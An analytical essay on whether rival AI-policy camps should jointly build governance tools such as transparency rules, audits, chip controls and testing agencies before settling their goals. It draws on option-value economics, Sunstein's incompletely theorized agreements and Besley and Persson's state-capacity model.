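# Is it wise to build shared AI governance tools while disagreement about their goals is left unsettled?

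## What does it mean to agree on AI governance tools but not on their goals?

AI governance is the set of laws, agencies, technical systems and company practices meant to direct how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Its supporters often agree on a tool but want it for different reasons. One person backs limits on selling advanced computer chips to China because she wants the United States to stay ahead. Another backs them because a government that can track chips could one day help stop dangerous AI projects everywhere, including American ones. Some essays on AI policy, including "Radical Optionality", argue that such people should build the tools now and debate their purpose later. Others answer that whoever controls a tool decides how it is used, so a group that helps build one may end up strengthening its opponents.

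In April 2025 two groups published rival accounts of the future of AI. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at practically any mental task. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) compared AI to electricity and expected it to change society over decades. Seven months later the two sides wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* together (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). In it they ask for laws that make developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, disclose their safety measures. They also want independent auditors to test the models during and at the end of training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and a legal safe harbour for outside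 researchers. Governments, they argue, should acquire the technical expertise to follow the industry and should watch for any company that lets AI rapidly improve AI in secret.

The essay came out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none. They say they disagree wildly about the longer term. The three *AI 2027* authors gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for "strong AGI", AI that can do virtually everything a top human remote worker can do, but faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

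### Facts and ends

Some disagreements about AI are about facts, such as how soon AI will automate its own research or whether it helps attackers more than defenders. Evidence can in principle settle these. Other disagreements are about which outcomes AI policy should bring about, and evidence may not change them at all. A rough way to distinguish the two is to ask whether both sides would still want different policies if they accepted the same forecast.

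By that test, most of the disagreement in *Common Ground* is factual. Its coauthors all agree that if companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the result would not be normal, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or lost its use. They doubt this will happen because they think progress has to wait for feedback from the real world. In July 2026, Narayanan repeated the condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*, writing that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. That same month, in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo put his median date for the full automation of AI research at the end of 2028, so if he is right, the evidence that would settle this disagreement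 should come soon.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that evidence is unlikely to resolve the differences between the camps. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they describe a worldview as a set of assumptions, vocabulary, ways of reading evidence and "(possibly) values" that reinforce one another. Reactions to benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, give this view some support. When AI systems reach expert scores on a benchmark, *AI 2027* treats the result as a step towards automated research, while Narayanan and Kapoor consider it a poor measure of real work.

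One of their disagreements does seem to be about goals. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Overwhelming proof of danger would satisfy that principle, but a forecast of a one-in-ten chance of disaster might not. How much risk a government must demonstrate before it restricts anyone is a question of values.

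Still, these authors are an easy case for joint tool-building because they fear many of the same things, including secret development and misaligned AI. They differ mainly over how likely those things are and what would contain them. Waiting for more evidence can bring such people together. It does much less to reconcile someone who wants American supremacy with someone who wants a worldwide halt, because new evidence that AI is powerful will probably make each want their own outcome more.

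### The camps and what they want

A camp is a group that shares a view of what AI policy should ultimately achieve. Four ends account for most of the argument.

People who put **national lead** first want their own country, usually the United States in this debate, to stay ahead of its rivals, especially China. Their usual objection to slowing down is that China would continue alone and gain a dangerous strategic advantage. Government analysts make this objection in the scenario that Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

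People who want **fast progress** with little regulation, often called accelerationists, hope AI will bring economic growth and medical cures, and they see delay as harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the 2024 fight over California's AI safety bill brought the bill's opponents together. Some were companies protecting their interests. Others were scholars and advocates of progress, many of whom, in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, thought the state was exceeding its legitimate authority.

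The **restraint** camp wants to slow or stop the most dangerous work. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's nonprofit, published *AI 2040*, which recommends that the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of letting it arrive in 2030, a course it calls Plan A. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) offers a draft treaty that sets no date and would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, but concedes that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

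Finally, some people care most about **rights and dispersed power**. Narayanan and Kapoor belong in this group because they say they worry about terrorism, cyberwarfare, the undermining of democracy and business practices that deepen inequality. They want defences spread across society and several regulators instead of one. In a related dispute about work, Unger and Narayanan (2026) object in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that too much AI research aims to replace workers and too little aims to make them more capable. They give technical and economic reasons, but if both directions are possible, the choice between them is largely about goals.

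Almost no one holds only one of these goals. Plan A is a plan for restraint, yet one of its four principles is to spread AI across many companies and countries, and Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers". Alexander promises the accelerationists growth of over 100 per cent a year in the 2030s and a cure for cancer by 2035, which is more than they ask for. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI to spread through the economy and want government to help.

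The camps therefore differ less in what they value than in what they would give up. Narayanan and Kapoor see an inescapable conflict between defending against a superintelligence, which means concentrating control over AI, and defending against people who misuse AI, which means preventing that concentration. Kokotajlo thinks a slow and transparent programme can deliver both safety and dispersed power, since those who are behind would have time to catch up. Someone who wants both may not learn which matters more to them until a particular tool forces the choice.

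### The instruments they share

A shared instrument is a law, power, agency or technical system that several camps support for different reasons. These are the main ones:

| Instrument | What it does | Why people with different ends want it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | Make developers disclose their safety measures and test results | Restraint: exposes reckless projects. Dispersed power: lets the public check on companies |
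| Independent audits | Bring outside experts in to test models and safety claims | Restraint: catches dangerous abilities early. Fast progress: gives customers grounds for trust |
| Incident reporting | Obliges companies to tell the authorities when an AI system causes harm | Restraint: gives early warning. Dispersed power: shows which harms are real |
| Whistleblower protection | Shields employees who reveal danger or wrongdoing from retaliation | Restraint: breaks the secrecy of a race. Rights: protects people against powerful employers |
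| Government testing and expertise | Gives the state its own staff and facilities for evaluating models | National lead: reveals military and cyber uses. Restraint: shows when to slow down |
| Chip export controls and chip tracking | Limit who can buy advanced AI chips and record where the chips are | National lead: holds rivals back. Restraint: makes a slowdown enforceable |
| Laboratory security | Protects a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from theft | National lead: denies them to rival states. Restraint: keeps dangerous models from spreading |

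Measures lower in the table have less support. Narayanan and Kapoor endorse transparency, reporting, whistleblower protection and government expertise as policies that help whatever AI turns out to be. In 2025 they rejected "nonproliferation" measures, which try to limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, and they included export controls among these. They have since softened a little. The journalist Derek Thompson argued in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026) that AI might justify extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that American chip controls are a "modest" step on which reasonable people can differ, though a weak way to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading. They added that even the measures both sides support had yet to produce concrete federal action.

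Chip controls also show how much an unsettled purpose can matter. One camp supports them in order to keep China behind, but under Plan A they would supply the groundwork for a treaty that lets China catch up. As Alexander describes the plan, the United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips. They would then locate existing chips from customer records and by finding the giant data centres that house most of them. The AI Futures Project estimates that these methods would account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Finally, the two countries would move the chips into licensed data centres that each side could audit. Alexander says that something like the licensing of chip buyers already exists, and that the deal would tighten it and let both countries take part in the auditing. He also notes that China would gain from an enforced tie because it is behind.

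### Deferral, compromise and persuasion

Deferral means building a shared tool while leaving the disagreement about goals for later. It differs from compromise, in which each side gives up part of its goal. Suppose one camp wants to ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and another wants no limits on them. A ban on only the most capable models would be a compromise.

Narayanan and Kapoor think compromise between the AI camps is unlikely to work, because a measure that helps against one danger can feed the other. Restricting models may contain a superintelligence but concentrates the market; opening them up disperses power but might let a superintelligence loose. Transparency, they say, requires no such bargain, since it reduces risk on either view. (They allow that lawmakers must still balance the interests of industry against everyone else's.)

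Persuasion is different again, because someone has to change their mind. *Common Ground* describes an attempt at this too, through joint work on measurements that would help to tell which of its two futures is arriving. Under deferral, nobody concedes anything or changes their mind. Each camp keeps its whole goal and hopes to pursue it later with a better tool, so deferral is easy to agree to but may disappoint somebody.

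When people defer a question of fact, they have some idea of when to return to it. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, cautiously recommend that governments promote competition and open models for now, and prepare to change course if AI's trajectory changes. A deferred dispute about goals has no such trigger. No event will show that it is time to choose between American primacy and a global halt, so somebody may end up making that choice simply by using the tool.

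In his case for Plan A, Alexander argues against leaving goals unsettled. To regulate AI or react to it, he writes, "you need to know what you're aiming for", and he complains that hardly anyone can picture AI going well. His objection applies to chip controls, whose design depends on whether the aim is to stay ahead of rivals or level with them, but less to whistleblower protection, which would look much the same under most goals.

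### The theory of agreeing on particulars

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (1995) named this kind of agreement in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*. He observed that people in legal disputes try to agree on the outcome of a case and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more specific. One judge might protect a whistleblower out of regard for free speech and another out of regard for public safety, yet both could sign the same ruling. Sunstein thought this kind of agreement was a source of social stability and a way for people to show one another respect. His lectures, *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, extend the idea to democratic discussion and begin with John Stuart Mill's remark that people with different ultimate standards often agree on secondary ends.

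People can also agree on an abstract goal but disagree about what it requires. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) distinguishes agreement on abstractions such as freedom of speech, which makes constitutions possible, from agreement on particular practices, which sustains life under them. In AI policy, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, proposes two prerequisites for benefiting from AI: conditions under which people keep meaningful agency alongside AI, and enough international stability to create those conditions. An accelerationist and an advocate of a halt could both accept these prerequisites and still disagree about how to meet them. If they instead agreed that auditors must test every frontier model, they would know what happens next and disagree only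 about the reasons for it.

The political scientist Charles Lindblom made a similar point about public administration decades earlier. In *The Science of "Muddling" Through*, Lindblom (1959) imagined an official in charge of inflation policy. In theory, the official would rank every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and calculate which policy served them best. In practice, he would pick a simple goal such as level prices, weigh it against a few others and ignore the rest. As the University of Utah's *Muddling Through* summarizes it, the usual test of a good policy is therefore that analysts agree on it, even if they don't agree that it best serves a common objective.

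Lindblom trusted this method partly because it takes modest steps. According to Social Science Works' *Charles Lindblom on the Market, Elites, Inequality and our Inability to Think*, he thought policymakers know too little for sweeping decisions and do better with manageable short-term problems and cautious trial and error. That works when later officials can correct earlier mistakes. A reporting rule for AI companies is modest and correctable enough to suit this approach. A worldwide system for locating and auditing chips is a much larger step, so agreement among its designers is weaker evidence that it is a good idea.

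In 2021 the researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied Sunstein's idea to the split between people concerned with AI's present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those concerned with what far more advanced systems might do. They proposed that such groups can set aside theoretical disagreements when the underlying dispute looks intractable and a shared practical problem is urgent. They suggested norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules for military AI, and measures against AI-generated disinformation. They argued for acting soon because AI policy was still flexible but would become harder to change as interests and public perceptions took shape, so a divided community could miss its chance to influence it.

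Stix and Maas acknowledged that an incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because the parties never establish its limits and may discover them only when they disagree over a new question. They considered such an agreement a stopgap, since people need the deeper debate over longer periods. An early deal on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. They admitted that their proposal assumes AI issues are urgent and the disputes intractable, which others might contest. They most feared agreement on vague principles, such as a call for responsible development, which would stifle the debate about goals without producing any policy.

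The two communities that Stix and Maas discussed, however, both wanted responsible and ethical AI. Neither was trying to win a contest between states or to keep regulators away from companies, so each ran less risk of helping to build something that the other would turn against it. Stix and Maas recommended joint research into when governance institutions become vulnerable to capture, in which a regulator comes to favour the interests of those it regulates. But the weaknesses they discussed at length were those of the agreement, not of an agency created under it. An agency also has staff, information and legal powers, which it keeps when the people who agreed to create it fall out or lose office.

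It can therefore be wise for some people, but not others, to build a shared instrument for governing AI before settling what it is for. The answer may differ for a camp that expects to direct the instrument, a camp that expects its opponents to direct it, and citizens who belong to no camp but will live under the result. It also depends on circumstances, including whether later evidence bears on the dispute, how easily a new government could redirect or dismantle the instrument, and what AI developers would do in the meantime if nobody built it.

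## Why might building capacity now keep later choices open?

The case for building first comes from economics. When a choice is irreversible and better information is on the way, keeping the choice open is valuable in itself. In AI policy, the choice is how to govern a technology whose capabilities nobody can forecast well. A government keeps that choice open by acquiring capacity, meaning the staff, information, legal powers and technical systems that let it act on AI.

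### What an open choice is worth

Economists have two similar terms for this kind of value. Burton Weisbrod introduced *option value* for cases where people know how they might use something but not whether they will. For example, a healthy person may be willing to help pay for a nearby hospital. *Quasi-option value* comes from Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, who asked in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) how to decide about projects that may permanently damage nature. *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016) quotes a definition of it as the difference between the best decision and one that ignores what people could learn by waiting. AI policy writers who mention option value usually mean Arrow and Fisher's idea.

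The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974). His example was a plan to run a ring road around Paris through public forests. To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the road would bring a benefit of 10. The forest will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18 to later generations, with equal odds, and in a few years people will know which. On average it is worth 9, so a planner who works with averages builds the road and expects to gain 1. A planner who waits gives up 2 of the road's benefit but can then choose to build only if the forest proves worthless. This planner gains 8 half the time and 0 the other half, when the forest is kept, for an average of 4. Waiting is therefore better by 3, which is the quasi-option value.

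Henry proved that planners who replace an uncertain quantity with its average make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Economists still dispute how widely the result holds. According to *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009), only people with a restricted class of preferences would always be more cautious when they expect to learn more. But *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the effect is more common than economists had recognised, though it fails when people are very unwilling to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

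In AI policy, the practical conditions probably matter more. People must learn something during the delay, the option must still be usable once they have learned it, and whoever chooses then must choose well. If Paris had sold the forest in the meantime, or a later mayor had ignored the findings, the planner would have gained nothing by waiting.

### Why lead times matter

The same arithmetic applies to a government deciding whether to build capacity. Suppose the capacity costs 1. With probability 0.3 a danger appears that everyone recognises, and the capacity is then worth 10. Otherwise nobody uses it. Its expected net value is

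0.3 × 10 − 1 = 2

so it is a good investment, even though the government will most likely never need it. It would break even if the probability of danger were only 0.1.

But money spent on capacity is hard to get back, and economists who study business investment have used the same theory to argue for delay. Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, concluded that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when delay would cost more than the expected value of the information gained by waiting. Robert Pindyck's *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* describes most business investments as ones where firms cannot recover the money but can usually wait until they know more about prices and markets.

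A government that could build its capacity overnight should therefore wait. It would pay the cost of 1 only if the danger appeared, so its expected net value would be 0.3 × (10 − 1) = 2.7, compared with 2 for building early. Building early is better only if capacity takes time to build. If a government that waits for the danger gets its capacity so late that it is worth 5 instead of 10, the expected net value of waiting falls to 0.3 × (5 − 1) = 1.2, which is 0.8 less than that of building early. With these numbers, the government should build early whenever starting late would reduce the capacity's value by more than about 23 per cent.

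Governments that wait to build capacity may not have it when they need it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Congress can take several years to act, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to a "country of geniuses". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, governments may want to intervene just when they have the least time to hire and train people. The argument for starting early is weaker for anything that officials could improvise in a few weeks.

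The example also optimistically assumes that the capacity will still work when the danger comes and that officials will use it well. If the chance of both is only one in two, the expected net value falls from 2 to 0.5, and if it is less than one in three, the capacity is not worth building. The example also assumes that capacity never does harm, which may be false if a rival camp gains control of how it is used.

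### *Radical Optionality*

In April 2026 two scholars at the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, set out this argument at length. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, propose that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term while rapidly building the institutions, information channels and legal authorities they would need in a wide range of futures. They make four assumptions:

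1. There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years. They define this as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution.
2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how society can best get the benefits while limiting the risks.
3. A technology this powerful, with serious national security implications, will inevitably require some government oversight.
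4. The capacity to govern it will take years to build, so society cannot wait until the technology exists.

They do not defend the first assumption, which others have debated at length. The fourth assumption is the lead-time condition. The second is the source of the uncertainty, but uncertainty is a reason to wait only if it will shrink, so much of their programme consists of ways for governments to learn more.

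Winter and Bullock reject both leaving AI to the market and imposing strict rules now. They sympathise with people who think regulators stifled nuclear power, but point out that hardly anyone would let private individuals buy nuclear weapons. If AI acquires comparable military uses, governments will step in, and an unprepared government may do so clumsily and too harshly. Against strict rules, they argue that governments have been bad at predicting technology, citing a 1992 American law on home taping that the personal computer soon made mostly obsolete. They also raise the familiar objection that research would continue in authoritarian states.

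Their first priority is information. Besides transparency laws, they want rules requiring developers to report more sensitive facts to a government office in confidence. They say the burden can be tiny, and cite a rule proposed by the Biden administration that would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months. Once such rules exist, auditors should check whether a company's safety policies are adequate and whether it follows them. Federal law should also protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken a law. California's new whistleblower protection for catastrophic risks covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address those risks.

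Agencies should be able to share information with one another and with allied governments, as the British and American AI institutes do when they test models jointly before release. Winter and Bullock would also let companies exchange certain safety information without fear of antitrust lawsuits.

Winter and Bullock want rules that officials can update. SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a leading reasoning model. The final training run of the model it was built on apparently cost less than $6 million. Had SB 1047 become law, its threshold would have been more or less obsolete, and changing it would have taken a new bill. Winter and Bullock would therefore let an agency define which models a law covers. They also favor if-then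 rules, which take effect only when a specified event occurs, and rules that require companies to reduce risk but let them decide how.

Governments should test frontier models themselves and subsidise independent testers. In the United States, the first step would be to establish the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, in law and give it more money and a wider mandate. The government should also write detailed but voluntary security standards to make it harder for foreign states to steal model weights, and could require companies to meet those standards to win federal grants and contracts.

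They consider hiring most important because every other measure needs people who understand the technology. They want higher pay and faster recruitment, and suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts officials could call on in an emergency. Britain's AI Security Institute gets roughly ten times as much money as CAISI, and they consider even that far too little. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Radical Optionality* that June, Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock (2026) discussed the risk that Europe will adopt rules without the expertise to enforce them.

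Finally, Congress should not override state AI laws before it has decided on a federal approach. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium from a budget bill. The moratorium's original version would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law regulating AI. Congress passes few laws, so Winter and Bullock expected the moratorium, if enacted, to stay in force with nothing to replace the state rules.

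### The price

The word "radical" refers to how much governments should be willing to spend. In his AI research newsletter, *Import AI 456*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) quotes the published essay, in which Winter and Bullock want governments to spend "an extraordinary amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preserving their options. In a preview copy, they went further and put the amount at "almost unlimited". They argued there that even if there is a 95 per cent chance of wasting the money, a 5 per cent chance of improving how the most important invention in history turns out would repay the cost a thousand times over.

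This is the earlier calculation with a smaller probability and a much larger benefit. At a probability of 5 per cent, capacity is worth building if its value when needed would be more than twenty times its cost, which is easy to believe of a small testing agency. But nearly any measure has a 5 per cent chance of doing some good, and many have a similar chance of doing harm on the same scale. Winter and Bullock deal with this by limiting the argument to measures that seem likely to help on balance. That is sensible, but they then have to show that each measure will help, and high stakes are not evidence that it will.

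Effort and political influence are also scarcer than money. A camp that uses its influence in Congress to get an agency funded has less left for its own goals.

### An offer to opposite camps

Winter and Bullock say their approach would suit people with very different expectations, and give Leopold Aschenbrenner and Vitalik Buterin as examples. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in his essays *Situational Awareness* that the American government would bar private companies from working on transformative AI and start its own project, run like a secret weapons programme and costing trillions of dollars, perhaps in 2027 or 2028. Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to avoid any such centralised and secretive project. He favours what he calls defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means developing technologies that help defenders more than attackers.

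Winter and Bullock reason that if Aschenbrenner is right, the project will go better when the government already has good information and qualified people. If Buterin's open future is better, they reason, a government with other good options is less likely to seize control in a panic.

Each half of this is plausible, but Buterin has more reason to hesitate than Aschenbrenner. The experts and secure channels that would let a government respond with a light touch would also make it easier to run the centralised project. Whether capacity makes such a project more or less likely depends on why governments take over technologies. Buterin gains from a better-informed state if they act out of panic and ignorance, but he may lose if they act because they see a military advantage and have the means to pursue it. Winter and Bullock assume that panic and ignorance are the more common reason, and they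 may be right, but Aschenbrenner wants the takeover for national security, which suggests that military advantage is.

They make a separate case to people who want stricter rules. They write that a treaty banning frontier AI development or a moratorium on data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon in America or Europe, whereas California and New York have already passed transparency laws. Someone who wants a ban should therefore, they argue, support the modest measures and keep campaigning for the ban. Bullock (2026) repeated the point in July, saying that for that person radical optionality does not go far enough but is still better than the status quo.

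A supporter of a ban probably loses nothing by backing whistleblower protection. This is less certain for the programme as a whole, because passing it could make a ban more or less likely. A new testing agency might find evidence that persuades the public to demand a ban, or it might reassure legislators that they have dealt with AI. Winter and Bullock argue against strict rules because regulatory regimes are path-dependent, so early choices make later changes difficult, but a light regime could prove just as hard to change.

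### Hammers and nails

Winter and Bullock consider the objection that regulators who gain new powers will imagine reasons to use them, so a government able to take drastic action will do so too early or unwisely. They admit that they cannot rule out abuse. They answer that elected officials should oversee the agencies, and that nothing on their list is a major power in itself, since an agency cannot do much damage with good staff and accurate test results. They also concede that badly written reporting duties could burden companies, and that overly broad whistleblower laws might help employees steal trade secrets.

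Clark agrees with all of their recommendations but is sceptical of this reply. He notes that a sufficiently motivated government can usually come up with a far more forceful version of a power than its drafters intended.

The second objection is that this flexibility can be undemocratic. An agency can respond to events faster if it may skip public comment on a proposed rule, but the public then loses a chance to influence the rule. Letting agencies rewrite definitions also moves decisions away from elected legislators, and the Supreme Court has recently limited how much Congress may delegate in this way. Winter and Bullock accept that flexibility and legitimacy often conflict, and say that legitimacy matters even more for AI than elsewhere. But they reply that an unprepared government might do something much less democratic, such as Aschenbrenner's project. This is a fair reason to prepare,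 but it does not show how much public comment a country should give up for speed.

Third, a government might use its capacity to entrench itself or punish its enemies. Because of this threat, Winter and Bullock would limit the powers they give to governments. They do not propose wider emergency powers, such as an expansion of the Defense Production Act, an American law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Many people who work on AI risk had wanted such powers because a runaway AI system or an engineered pandemic would require quick executive action. Winter and Bullock mention the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which the government seemed to them to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against a domestic company. They would also forbid officials to use AI systems that fail to refuse illegal orders in tests.

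Their reply to the first objection fits badly with their worry about the third. In the United States, they rely on Congress and the White House to restrain overzealous agencies. That may well work when an agency gets carried away, but it will not help much if the White House is directing the abuse. A reader who commented on Bullock's July article noted that the Supreme Court had ruled on 29 June that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission, which has dealt with privacy and AI, at will. The reader thought this would make it very hard to build an expert staff there.

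Leaving out emergency powers also creates a gap. Suppose government testers find that a new model could help terrorists make a biological weapon. They could warn the company and the public, but if the company went ahead anyway, the information-gathering and hiring measures would not let them stop it. Officials would have to use existing emergency powers or ask Congress, which passed only 27 laws in 2023, to act. An if-then rule could close the gap, since Congress would approve the restriction in advance. But the camps would have to settle much of the argument they had hoped to postpone, because they would need to agree now on what should trigger the restriction and what it should forbid.

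A final objection is that private organisations could do the job, for instance independent bodies that compete to certify AI companies. Winter and Bullock support such schemes but note that the leading proposals, one of them co-written by Clark, all depend on a competent government office to license the certifiers. An industry group also cannot force a company to obey a standard the company has decided to ignore.

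### How cheap, and how neutral?

In announcing the essay, LawAI concedes that some safety measures slow innovation, and claims only that another class of measures does not do so to any significant extent. This claim is convincing for transparency, reporting and whistleblower protection. When the Biden administration proposed its reporting rule, the companies asked for changes to its details but did not object to the basic idea. Audits are more of a burden, as Winter and Bullock acknowledge, because outsiders have to see valuable secrets. Hiring and testing cost mainly public money. Security could be expensive for companies, particularly if they have to keep out a rival state's intelligence services. A standard is no longer entirely voluntary when a company needs to meet it to win government contracts.

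The claim to neutrality is weaker. When Winter and Bullock discuss sharing information between countries, they have allies and democracies in mind, which suits people who put a national lead first but does little for those who want a treaty between the United States and China. Their position on state laws is not neutral either. After the moratorium failed in 2025, many Republicans and one or two influential Democrats in Congress still treated preemption as a priority, according to LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*. Someone who thinks state rules are stifling AI will see the advice to wait as a win for the other side.

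Protecting model weights raises a harder problem for the camp that wants dispersed power. A company can publish its secret weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Anyone who wants to keep choices open therefore has some reason to discourage the open models that many in that camp favour.

The largest departure from neutrality is the advice to hold off on restrictions. Arrow and Fisher concluded that where an activity may do irreversible harm, an efficient policy will generally restrict it to some extent. Supporters of restraint can apply this to AI development, since nobody could undo the release of a hostile superintelligence. Winter and Bullock worry more about regulation that is hard to undo. They admit that no one can tell for certain whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh its risks, and they rely on the rule of thumb that new technologies have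 usually been good for society in the long run. An accelerationist would accept that rule, but someone who fears extinction would object that the historical record could not include a technology that killed everybody, because no one would have survived to consult it.

Supporters of optionality disagree about what it includes and when the waiting should end. Amodei counts export controls on chips among the policies that preserve it, but Winter and Bullock do not include them in their measures. In June 2026 he wrote that such policies "are not enough" and that it was time for binding rules. He argued that frontier models should undergo compulsory testing by qualified outsiders and that the government should be able to block those that pose unacceptable risks. His main evidence was Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many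 of them critical. Two months earlier, Winter and Bullock had treated the same model as a reason to protect whistleblowers.

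## What is the option worth if a rival may end up holding it?

The argument for building early left out who would be in charge. It also assumed that nobody would use the capacity unless a danger appeared, but an agency with staff, data and legal powers seldom sits idle for years. When there is no emergency, whoever directs it can use it for other purposes, and a camp that helped build it may object to them.

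### Sharing a tool with an opponent

Take two camps, A and B, and keep the earlier figures for each: a cost of 1, a benefit of 10 if the danger appears and a probability of 0.3, for an expected net value of 2. In the other 70 per cent of cases the controller, meaning whoever directs the tool at the time, uses it for its own ends. This is worth 6 to the controller's camp and −8 to the other camp. If A has a probability p of being the controller, its expected net value is

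2 + 0.7 × (6p − 8(1 − p))

The numbers are only illustrative. If A and B are equally likely to gain control, each can expect 1.3. If A's chance, p, is only 20 per cent, it can expect −1.64, so it would be better off without the tool, even though the tool would protect it from a danger it fears. A breaks even when p is about 37 per cent. The same is true of B with the chances reversed, so both camps can expect to gain only when p is between about 37 and 63 per cent.

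Suppose that safeguards, such as legal limits on what the controller may do, cut the loss from 8 to 4. Both camps then gain whenever p is between about 11 and 89 per cent.

| Chance that A controls the tool | A's net value, loss of 8 | B's net value, loss of 8 | A's net value, loss of 4 | B's net value, loss of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.62 | 5.22 | −0.10 | 5.50 |
| 20% | −1.64 | 4.24 | 0.60 | 4.80 |
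| 37% | 0.03 | 2.57 | 1.79 | 3.61 |
| 50% | 1.30 | 1.30 | 2.70 | 2.70 |

With a loss of 8, the two camps' net values add up to 2.6 whatever p is, so in principle they could always strike a deal. When A has a 20 per cent chance of control, B could give A 2 of its expected 4.24 and both would come out ahead. But most of what B could offer is a promise to behave well in office, and A would have to build the tool before finding out whether B kept that promise.

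The probability p should also reflect control over the tool's whole life. A party that has just won an election may have nearly complete control for a few years and little better than even odds after that. If it builds something that lasts for decades, it should put p closer to a half than to one. Camps may well misjudge p. If A and B each think they have a 70 per cent chance of control, each expects to gain 3.26 and they agree at once, but at least one of them is overestimating its chance. Opponents may therefore agree quickly only because both expect to win.

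Assuming only two camps also favors the case for building, since the AI debate has at least four. If each had a one-in-four chance of control and feared the other three equally, each would expect to lose 1.15, and nobody would agree to build. But the camps don't fear one another equally. Someone who wants dispersed power might tolerate an accelerationist running a testing agency but not a government that wants a single national AI project. Each camp therefore has to estimate how often someone it could accept would be in charge.

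A's choice also depends on how likely the danger is. If its probability were above one half instead of 0.3, A would gain from building even if B were certain to control the tool forever. So the more likely people think an AI catastrophe is, the less reason they have to care who runs the agency.

### Why governments build capacity, or don't

In *The Origins of State Capacity*, the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson study the same problem for the state as a whole. They object that economists usually assume a government can collect whatever taxes it chooses, when many can't. Collecting an income tax takes inspectors, records and a system for monitoring compliance, which Besley and Persson call fiscal capacity. A government must decide whether to pay for these things, knowing that its opponents may inherit them.

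In its simplest version, the model in Besley and Persson's *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (2009) has two periods and two groups, each with half the country's population. The group in power in the first period, the incumbent, decides how much to invest in fiscal capacity for the second. The opposition then takes over with probability γ.

With probability φ, the second period brings a common need, for which defence against invasion is their usual example. Any government then spends all its revenue on meeting that need, and each unit is worth α to everybody, where α is more than 2. If there is no common need, whoever governs taxes both groups and gives the proceeds to its own. Since that group is half the population, each unit of revenue per head is worth 2 to its members. The other group gets nothing. For the incumbent, the expected value of a unit of future revenue is therefore

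φα + (1 − φ)(1 − γ) × 2

The incumbent invests in fiscal capacity if this is more than 1, which is what the money is worth to people who keep it.

As an invented example, if φ is 0.2 and α is 3, the chance of a common need contributes 0.6. If the incumbent has an even chance of losing power, the prospect of handing out money to its own side adds 0.8. The total is 1.4, so it invests. If its chance of losing is 80 per cent, that prospect adds only 0.32 and the total is 0.92. It then builds no fiscal capacity, because the capacity would probably serve its opponents, and the country is less able to defend itself as a result. Camp A refuses to build the AI tool for the same reason when its chance of control is too low.

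Common interests can overcome this fear. If φ is more than one half, the incumbent invests no matter how likely it is to lose, because the first part of the formula alone is more than 1. Political stability, meaning a low γ, also encourages investment.

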